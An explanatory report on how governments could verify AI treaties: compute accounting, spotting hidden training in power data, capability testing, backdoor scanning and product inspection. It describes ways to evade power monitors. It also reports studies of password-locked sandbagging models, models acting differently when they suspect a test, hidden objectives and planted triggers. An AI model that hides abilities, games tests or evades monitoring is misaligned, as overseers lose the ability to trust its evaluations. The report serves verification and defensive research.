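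The limit falls to 5.9 percent under the tightest restrictions, which include letting the verifier rerun declared work under the conditions observed in the data center. In the example, this equals 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the five-point error in utilization allows. Accounting also makes reruns more trustworthy, because it limits the spare computing power a cheat could use to prepare false records. But the operator could inflate the account by declaring the same job twice or padding a program with useless operations, so the verifier has to look for both.

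The meters must also cover all the power entering the site. Parshall suggests comparing their readings with the grid's own records, which could reveal power going to undeclared chips elsewhere on the site.

### Telling training from inference by its rhythm

A power meter may be more useful for showing what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange updates. Their power use falls by about 30 percent during each pause. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at random and the servers keep regrouping them.

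Scher and Thiergart noted that power use during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 sometimes changed by tens of megawatts at once, such as when many chips started or stopped together. They thought an operator could easily disguise these jumps, for example by adding servers gradually. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say the regular rhythm of training is harder to hide. They wrote a program that divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames and looks for a rhythm that persists from one frame to the next, even if it slowly speeds up or slows down. Sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use the same method to follow faint signals whose frequency drifts.

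The program detected at least 96 percent of simulated training runs from five minutes of data when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of honest cases. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent of runs, but only 23 percent when the rhythm drifted. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding. Random pauses between steps hid at most 24 percent of the five-minute windows and made training take 2.6 times as long. Varying the amount of work in each step, in its strongest form, hid 73 percent of the windows without slowing the chips down, but the model learned less from each operation and needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

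A real training run lasts much longer than five minutes, which gives the verifier more evidence. But a day has 288 five-minute windows, so testing each one separately with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows, aiming for one false alarm per thousand honest sites over the whole period. After a day, this test had caught 87 percent of the runs that used the strongest disguise. Most of the rest would have escaped no matter how long the verifier watched.

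All these detection rates come from simulated power data. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with a real data center. They measured the overhead of the best disguise on a model with only 30 million weights. A battery that charged during each pause and discharged during each burst could also flatten the signal, in which case the verifier would need another meter between the battery and the chips. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, also draws power in a regular pattern.

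Other experiments in 2026 used real chips but placed the sensors much closer to them. As Kimpson and colleagues report, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a very fast probe around a chip's power cables and told training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Four ways of hiding reduced the operator's speed by 28 to 69 percent. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chips themselves and reached 98.2 percent accuracy, but only 43 to 87 percent when the hardest jobs were disguised. Their method also requires a verifier to trust the readings from the operator's chips. No one has yet tested a large real cluster with a meter outside the operator's control. Kimpson and colleagues plan to do so but don't yet have the equipment.

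### Shared, secret and ambiguous work

A cloud data center may serve thousands of customers. Baker and colleagues suggest letting small customers state that their work followed the rules, because a large violation would need an implausible number of them to collude. The verifier would check a few identities to make sure one large customer wasn't posing as many small ones. Large customers could keep their own records and produce them on request. Some AI companies offer to store none of a customer's data, which would make it impossible to rerun the work to check it. Storing the data would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it.

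Power readings are harder to interpret at such a site. In the simulations, the program still found a training run that made up only a fifth of the AI load. But if the agreement lets customers train small models, the meter will pick up the rhythms of many permitted runs, and it can't reliably show how large each run is.

**Work other than AI.** AI chips can also simulate weather or search for drugs. The simplest solution is to move such work to ordinary processors. Otherwise the verifier can often rerun part of a simulation between two saved states, much as it would rerun training. A few results, such as those of cryptocurrency mining, are quick to check directly. The verifier can also consider whether the declared work is plausible. Baker and colleagues would be suspicious of an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations.

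An army that rents space in a declared data center may refuse to put its models on any computer that a rival has helped to inspect, however well its secrets are protected. Exempting the army's chips from inspection would leave a large gap. If 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s were exempt, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in 30 days at 40 percent utilization, enough to reach the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training. An exemption would therefore need its own limit on chips, or slow network links that make large training runs impractical. Keeping secret work out of buildings that inspectors visit would also help.

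**Inference that improves a model.** Developers now often have a model write many solutions to a problem, mark them automatically and train it on the best ones. Writing the solutions is inference, and it can take most of the computation. If it takes 95 percent of a 10^25 FLOP project, the training steps use 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban. An operator could honestly declare the inference, pass every rerun and carry out the training steps on a few chips elsewhere. The power readings would also match the declaration, because the data center would have done only inference.

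An agreement could close part of this gap by counting the computation spent on producing training data toward the limit on training. The verifier would then have to find out where a model's outputs went, which is difficult because text is easy to copy. Baker and colleagues list another constraint that would help, which is to require a declared training history for any model used on a large scale. An operator who improved a model in secret would then have to explain its origin before running it on thousands of monitored chips, though the rule could still miss a model used only on a small scale.

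### The case that governments could verify data-center rules

Another report from July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments could not yet verify rules on data-center computing, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers, and they would need a data center that both sides had verified, where they could test each other's declarations without revealing the contents. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the report predicts only limited verification even after five years.

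Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that better methods may quickly let developers do more with the same amount of computation, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. A system that worked under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

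They reach broadly the same conclusion as Baker and colleagues, who expect verification to become possible eventually but set no date. The two conclusions are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage helped write both reports. Both also depend on work that had hardly begun. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware methods more broadly. By comparison, the 10,000 H100s in the example would cost $300 million at $30,000 each.

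## Testing model weights for abilities they do not show

Even a perfect account of a data center's work leaves the verifier with a file of weights and no list of what the model can do. If an agreement forbids models that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, someone has to test the finished model. A test in which the model succeeds settles the question. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but there are three other possibilities:

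- **Missed ability.** The model could do the task, but the testers didn't ask in the right way, supply the right tools or try often enough.
- **Triggered ability.** Someone trained the model to do the task only when the input contains a secret word or pattern. Security researchers call this a backdoor.
- **Restorable ability.** The model can't do the task now, but brief further training would change that.

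Inspectors can't rule out any of these by reading the weights. A large model has more than a hundred billion weights, each takes part in many different calculations, and researchers have no general method for finding the ones that together produce an ability. They can build a probe, a small classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity, but that activity occurs only while the model is processing an input. An inspector who doesn't know the right question or the secret trigger may never produce the activity that would reveal the ability. A restorable ability is even harder to find, because it depends on what the weights would become after more training.

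### Trying hard to get a result

Testers give the model tasks that stand in for the forbidden one. They try to bring out its best performance by varying the instructions, adding a web browser or a computer terminal, allowing more time to reason, and repeating the attempt. A good score is strong evidence of the ability if the tasks are well chosen, but a bad score does not rule the ability out, because more effort might have revealed it.

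Testers need many attempts to reliably detect an ability that a model shows only rarely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a model solves a task 1 percent of the time, a tester has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it solved in 10 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 300. After n failures in a row, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 3/n. After 100 failures, the rate could therefore still be about 3 percent, which may be enough for a user who can check answers easily.

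In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They got this number by extending a curve, so it is rough. Other ways of using more computation helped little, and having several copies of the model vote on the answer did not improve its biology scores at all.

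A model's refusals can completely hide an ability. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to stop refusing and gave it extra training in biology, it beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. A verifier who tested only the released version would have mistaken what was mostly refusal for a lack of ability.

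Scores can also be misleadingly high. WMDP-Bio, a widely used multiple-choice test on dual-use biology, offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25 percent. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. If a treaty set its limit at a particular score, the test would have to be examined just as carefully.

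### Fine-tuning a model for harm before release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the released version is only a starting point for an attacker, who can train it further (fine-tuning). Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking:

1. **Assume an attacker.** Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team with good software, its own specialist data and at least $1 million for computing. The team could not have built such a model from scratch.
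2. **Remove the refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
3. **Train for the subject.** For biology they used specialist questions and a web browser. For hacking they used 264 practice exercises.
4. **Compare.** They tested the result against other open-weight models and against o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level.

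On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3. Its hacking scores hardly changed, and on a set of practice networks every model scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the "High" level in biology or hacking, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

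Finding no forbidden ability this way is stronger evidence than finding none through prompting alone, because the test covers abilities that can be restored as well as those that prompting missed. The result still applies only to one team's data, tools and budget. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The result will also become less reliable over time. Many of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, and because the weights will remain public, people could later run the model with better software that might compensate for some of them.

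OpenAI was also testing its own product and deciding whether to release it. For an agreement between rivals, the verifier's own experts would have to repeat the testing, and they would need the weights and a large secure cluster.

### Leaving the material out

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text and others on the same collection with documents related to biological threats filtered out.

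The strictest version of the filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the main collection. A milder version sent some of these documents to a small classifier, which restored many harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. Models trained on the filtered data scored at chance level on the harder version of the biology test, and their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

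The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within several hundred steps. One of these methods failed even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A likely reason, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

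Removing only part of the training data on a subject may do little to limit a model's ability in it. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, yet the model did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that cut.

A clean result after filtering and retraining suggests that the model never learned the material, but doesn't show that the model can't use it when a prompt supplies it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and none of the defenses in the study withstood a combination of attacks. The study also used small models and multiple-choice questions, which measure knowledge rather than laboratory skill. Filtering probably works best for facts found in a limited number of documents. Hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming that a developer could hardly remove it this way, although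 the study did not test that.

### Blind audits

The experiments described so far measured abilities that nobody had deliberately hidden. To test whether auditors could catch a dishonest developer, researchers ask one team to hide something in a model and another to look for it.

Anthropic ran an early exercise of this kind in 2025. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had neither the weights nor the training data and could only use the model as a customer would, did not. The exercise did not measure how often teams would report a hidden goal in a model that had none, because they were given no such models to examine.

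*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AISI ran later that year, which included models that were not sandbagging. "Sandbagging" means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise each of these two models' scores by at least 10 percentage points, to show that the ability was there. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the two.

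In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three others, some of which had odd but harmless habits. In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. It judged two of the five correctly, still slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

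Training was much better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that an ability had been deliberately hidden. A treaty verifier may not need that proof if the treaty limits what a model can do, because a model that gains a forbidden ability from one example is a problem whether or not the ability was deliberately hidden.

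To use this remedy, a verifier would need a correct example of the forbidden task itself, or of something very close to it, because examples from other tasks did not work. Few governments would want to write down and share such an example for weapons work. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that conceal abilities for reasons of their own. They could not estimate a general detection rate because they had only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round.

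Auditors also have to consider whether a model behaves differently during a test. Frontier models now often suspect that they are being tested, and some write this in their reasoning before they answer. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

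A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting but improper shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at a task, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and its author calls it very tentative. It also concerns conduct, which is harder to test than ability. Testers can train a model to show what it can do, but training it to behave differently would change the conduct they want to observe.

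### Retraining cost as conversion time

For a model, the closest equivalent of conversion time is the cost of retraining it until it has the forbidden ability. The time itself follows from that cost and the available chips:

conversion time ≈ time to gather the data + training operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second).

The studies above suggest very different costs depending on why the ability is missing.

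| Why the model doesn't show the ability | Retraining needed to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Someone trained it to underperform on the test | One correct example, in the AISI game |
| Someone suppressed the knowledge after training | Usually no more than several hundred steps |
| A filter removed the material before training | More than the 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* |
| There is no trained model to start from | The whole training run: 550 billion tokens for the *Deep Ignorance* models |

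The attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran on two H200s for 17 hours, or 34 chip-hours. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so by a rough calculation the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unregistered could do the same work in a little over two hours. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the attack used about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The draft requires monitoring starting at almost 800 times that amount.

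Because the attack fell short, two hours is a minimum. The maximum is the time needed to train the model again from scratch on unfiltered data. That takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 17 days at the speed assumed earlier for 16 H100s. So the conversion time for this model is between two hours and 17 days, plus the time to collect the data. The IAEA's conversion time for plutonium metal, 7 to 10 days, falls within that range. The maximum is this short only because the model is small. Training a frontier model from scratch on the same 16 chips would take many years.

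Collecting the data may take longer than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts. They avoid overstating the significance of the 10,000 steps, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

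An agreement could classify models by how much retraining they need to regain a forbidden ability, much as the IAEA sets stricter deadlines for material that is closer to being usable in a bomb. A model that regains the ability from a few examples would count as already having it. A model that needs weeks on a large cluster might be acceptable if inspectors watch such clusters. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the $1 million attack that OpenAI imagined would use 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent of full speed. The MIRI draft would forbid this attack because it bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. The much smaller attack in *Deep Ignorance* would go unnoticed.

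The comparison with uranium is limited because each new bomb needs more material, whereas once one person has successfully retrained a model, everyone else can copy the result. Testers would therefore have to estimate the fewest resources that any capable holder of the weights would need for retraining, and repeat the estimate as methods and data improve.

### Scanning for planted triggers

A trigger can be any word or pattern, so testers can't try them all. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search without knowing the trigger or what it does:

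1. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation. Models with a backdoor then tend to repeat fragments of the examples used to plant it, often including the trigger.
2. It picks out strings of text that stand out in these fragments.
3. It puts each string into ordinary prompts and looks for two signs. The model may concentrate on the string almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output may become nearly the same every time.
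4. It ranks the strings by how strongly they show these signs. The match need not be exact, since part of a trigger often works too.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The scanner did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, and reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six such models.

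A second approach looks for the general theme of a trigger. Researchers had earlier built a model that repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to that model, phrases about deployment ranked highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to archaic role-play. Such results would give an investigator a lead but no proof. Both triggers were made of meaningful words, which probably made them easier to find than random characters would be.

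Once a trigger is present, probes can detect that a model is about to misbehave. In controlled experiments, they separated such cases from normal ones almost perfectly. They are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing it in a laboratory, where the trigger may never appear.

A clean scan makes a backdoor with a short, fixed trigger less likely in a model of modest size. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor in a frontier model, or against one that a government designed to evade the scanner. Microsoft recommends using its scanner alongside other defenses.

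### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) showed that better scanners will not always help. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company keeps a secret key and delivers a classifier that works normally. With the key, the company can change any application very slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one, except by luck. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

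They prove two main results:

- **Against testers who can only submit inputs**, a company can add a backdoor to any model. It uses digital signatures, the technique that software firms use to prove that an update is theirs. Without the key, testers can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.
- **Against inspectors who have the weights and the training data**, the proof covers two simple kinds of model that start from randomly drawn numbers. The company follows the agreed method on the agreed data, and cheats only in how it draws those numbers. Inspectors could see the numbers too and still not notice.

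Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. For the second, one such problem is finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice (a regular grid of points). Cryptographers have relied on similar assumptions for years, but nobody has proved them.

The second result does not cover large language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far it extends to other training methods. It also concerns flipping a classifier's answer, which is simpler than concealing a skill such as planning a cyberattack. The proof shows that an undetectable backdoor is possible, but it is not evidence that any particular model has one. It does rule out a general method of certifying, from the finished weights alone, that a model of the kinds covered has no backdoor.

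Training records don't solve this problem by themselves, since the rigged numbers look random afterwards, so the verifier has to act before training starts. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together, and that someone then check that the trainer followed the agreed method. Two rival governments could each choose a number in secret, commit to it, then reveal it and use the sum of the two. The sum would be random if either government had chosen its number at random. Rerunning a sample of the training, as described earlier, could provide part of the check. This approach works only when both sides have agreed on the training method, because a developer who also chooses the method has many more opportunities to cheat.

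A newer result is more encouraging about backdoors planted through training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only by labeling some training examples as triggers. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize the trigger, a defender can use the same training to teach another model to recognize it, with no more labeled examples than the attacker used. If the trigger's rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could learn to recognize the trigger of every backdoor that worked.

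However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which the weights alone don't provide. Complete training records would contain the attacker's examples, but inspectors would still have to recognize them among billions of ordinary ones. The result also doesn't apply to a backdoor that someone writes directly into the weights or plants through rigged random numbers.

### Testing the weights or checking their history

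A verifier can therefore test a finished model, check how its developer made it, or do both. The two approaches have different blind spots.

| Question | Testing the finished weights | Checking how they were made |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a forbidden ability? | A success proves it; a failure depends on how hard the testers tried | Data and computation give only a rough indication |
| Would brief retraining add the ability? | Testers can try it and record the cost | Records can show whether the model ever saw the material |
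| Is there a planted trigger? | Scans find some kinds | Agreed data, methods and random numbers close the main routes |
| Does it work for a model of unknown origin? | Yes | No |
| What must the developer reveal? | The weights, or controlled access to them | Usually the code and data as well |

Checking a model's training history protects better than testing against a developer who hides something on purpose, because inspectors don't have to guess the trigger. But it depends on inspectors catching the training run while it happens and on the records being genuine. It also can't replace testing, since a model's abilities are hard to predict from its training. Testing may be the only option for a model that a state captured, bought or downloaded.

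Both approaches apply only to the file the inspectors have. A fingerprint of the weights can show that a data center is running the file the inspectors tested, but it can't rule out other versions. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models of the same design and published both. A state could do the same but submit only the filtered one. The inspectors might test it for months and correctly find it harmless while the unfiltered version was stored in another building.

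## Checking commercial products for hidden or locked functions

Most customers of AI companies never receive a model's weights. They buy a product that combines software with hardware, settings and often a connection back to the maker. Equipment such as a phone mast or a bus may contain a part or a remote function that the maker didn't disclose. An AI service may openly run a model that can do much more than the service allows. In both cases, the capability can be present from the day of purchase, whereas the *Zhong Da 79* gained its capability only when someone loaded launch containers onto it.

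### Reading Huawei's code in Banbury

In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Its staff of about 40 examined the equipment Huawei sold to British phone and internet companies. Huawei owned the center, but the staff held the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the center's independence every year. From 2014 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), or of its predecessor, chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

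The center completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the network operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. But its staff were reading source code, the text that programmers write. Equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions that a supplier produces from the source code in a process called a build. A dishonest supplier could show inspectors clean source code and ship a binary made from something else. Ruling this out takes four steps:

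1. Obtain the source code and the exact tools and settings that the supplier used for the build.
2. Repeat the build independently.
3. Compare the result with the version the supplier released, and explain every difference.
4. Confirm that the equipment in the network runs that version.

The center could not do this reliably because Huawei's build process was disorderly. Build machines held leftovers from earlier builds. Some tools were long out of support and could turn the same source code into different binaries. Components with identical version numbers differed significantly. The center had managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that none of them used.

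The board concluded that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state. That judgment covered only the defects the center had found, so it did not rule out interference in binaries that nobody had matched to their source code. Intent also matters less than it seems, because anyone who learns of an accidental flaw may be able to exploit it as they would a planted one.

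The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* again reported only limited assurance. During 2020, Huawei supplied eight builds that the center could link to their source code, and it promised the same for every official release of its carrier products sold in Britain from that December. Matching builds to source code is therefore possible, but reaching eight took ten years. A match also doesn't show that the code is good. The board's *Annual Report 2021* found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software. By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027, after new American sanctions made the NCSC doubt that it could still provide enough assurance about some products.

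### A bus inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses in an isolated environment inside a mountain. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter published the results in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*.

The Yutong bus could receive software updates over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card, and this connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or disable it. Ruter did not report a hidden part or an attempt to stop a bus. ScandAsia describes the access as legitimate and meant for maintenance. The cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive remote updates.

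Fortune (2025) opened its report by saying the test showed the manufacturer "could remotely turn them off", without the qualifier "in theory". Yutong contradicted Ruter, calling remote control "technically impossible" (Sustainable Bus, *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). It also said it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and only for comfort, display and diagnostic functions. This second claim could be true even if Ruter is right, because Yutong was describing its usual updates, while Ruter was describing what the connection would allow. A verifier has to judge what the connection allows, because future updates may differ from past ones.

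### Radios in solar equipment

Inverters connect solar panels and batteries to the power grid. Many have a declared maintenance connection, which power companies normally put behind a firewall. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in a story carried by TechCentral, that American experts had taken equipment apart and found communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and cellular radios in some batteries, that the product documents did not list. A separate radio could let someone bypass the firewall.

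The story relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices there were. The US Energy Department said the function "may not have malicious intent". For example, a manufacturer might have reused a circuit board designed for a model with a mobile connection.

An August 2025 advisory from the Federal Highway Administration appeared to confirm the earlier story but may partly repeat it. The transport department said the advisory "summarises public and unclassified reporting", according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). pv magazine quoted a complaint that the advisory didn't make clear which equipment was suspect.

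The fear is that someone could switch off many inverters at once. Experts told Reuters that control over 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. An industry group links more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity to Chinese-made inverters, so an attacker would need to control less than 2 percent of it. This is a good reason to inspect inverters, but the public evidence supports only the claim that some products contained undocumented radios. It does not show who wanted them there or whether anyone could have used them to cause a blackout.

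### Opening the box or cutting the connection

A teardown, in which inspectors take a product apart, can reveal an undeclared radio even if it has never transmitted. Inspectors compare each part with the manufacturer's list and investigate anything extra. If 1 percent of units contain the radio, opening 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the manufacturer put radios only in units for one power company, inspectors would have to sample that company's equipment. A teardown reveals little about declared parts. It would have found the SIM card in the Yutong bus, but not what the manufacturer could do through it.

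The highway advisory recommended listing all inverters, scanning for unexpected radio signals, disabling or removing undocumented radios, and separating networks so that a compromised device can't reach the rest. A scan can check many devices without anyone having to open them, but it misses a radio that stays silent until needed.

Isolation can work even if nobody has found the dangerous function. The Yutong bus had only one route between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter could block that route. Ruter also began delaying incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached the bus. It warned that newer buses will be harder to protect because their systems are more closely integrated. Isolation fails if the device has a second, undeclared radio, so it works best after a teardown. It also can't stop a function programmed to start on a certain date.

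### Finding out what an AI can command

The same approach can be used on a machine that contains AI. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers how an inspector could find out whether a system contains AI and which functions the AI could control. Its main example is a military drone whose owner has promised that a human will make every decision to fire.

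The drone's owner would open only the parts of its software that matter, such as the weapons controls, to inspectors as a "verification zone". Everything else could stay closed in "quarantine zones", which inspectors would assume contain AI. Inspectors would then trace where the weapons controls get their instructions. They could certify the drone only if any instruction to fire had to come from a human operator and pass only through parts they had inspected.

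The zones need a barrier between them. The designer could leave them physically unconnected, or send all instructions between them through a small "checkpoint" program that inspectors can read. The checkpoint might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but block any command to fire. The Yutong bus's single outside connection is a convenient place for a checkpoint. Many existing military systems are more tightly interconnected, and Mittelsteadt expects they would need substantial redesign.

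Inspectors could also look for AI chips in the weapons controls. This would reveal fewer secrets, but Mittelsteadt recommends it only as an initial check because ordinary processors can also run AI. They are slower but may be enough for a small drone. The idea also relied on a 2019 forecast that specialized chips would soon dominate AI systems. The MIRI treaty acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other processors.

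### One set of weights, several products

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could use its hacking skills to secure important software. On June 9 it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. It also released Claude Mythos 5 to the selected organizations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5".

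The difference lies in the safeguards around the model. Smaller AI systems called classifiers watch for requests on sensitive subjects. In Fable 5's apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Anthropic reported at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It also planned a third version for biologists:

| Product | Customers | Hacking safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
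|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public | On | On |
| Mythos 5 | Selected cyber defenders | Off | On |
| Planned biology program | Selected researchers | On | Off |

An inspector who tested only Fable 5 for hacking would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 perform similarly on such tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher at turning software flaws into attacks. Getting from Fable 5's result to Mythos 5's requires no retraining, so the conversion time is the time needed to change the settings. The classifiers would not restrict someone who stole the weights.

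Which product to test depends on what an agreement limits. If it limits what the public can do, inspectors should test Fable 5 with its safeguards on and try to get around them. They should also test Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over. Axios wrote that it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, but it can still do some security work. When Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 and found that it could identify the same software flaws.

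If the agreement limits what a company or its government possesses, inspectors need access to the model without the classifiers. Even Mythos 5 may decline some requests, so Anthropic ran some of its biology tests on an earlier version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Inspectors would have to ask for such a version too.

### Proving which model answers

All public information about what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share comes from Anthropic. Anthropic had little reason to invent a connection that invites more scrutiny, but a verifier dealing with a rival state would want proof. Fable 5's apps show users which model handled a request. Software developers who connect to it directly get a refusal with a reason, or can choose to have the weaker model answer, in which case the response records the switch. These notices are useful to honest customers, but they aren't independent evidence because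 the provider writes them.

A provider can also weaken a model's answers without telling users. The first version of the *System Card*, as quoted on the forum Hacker News, described safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models and would "not be visible to the user". By June 11, Anthropic had replaced them with a safeguard that switches to an Opus model. If the original safeguards had stayed, an inspector testing the public product could have underestimated the model's skill at AI research.

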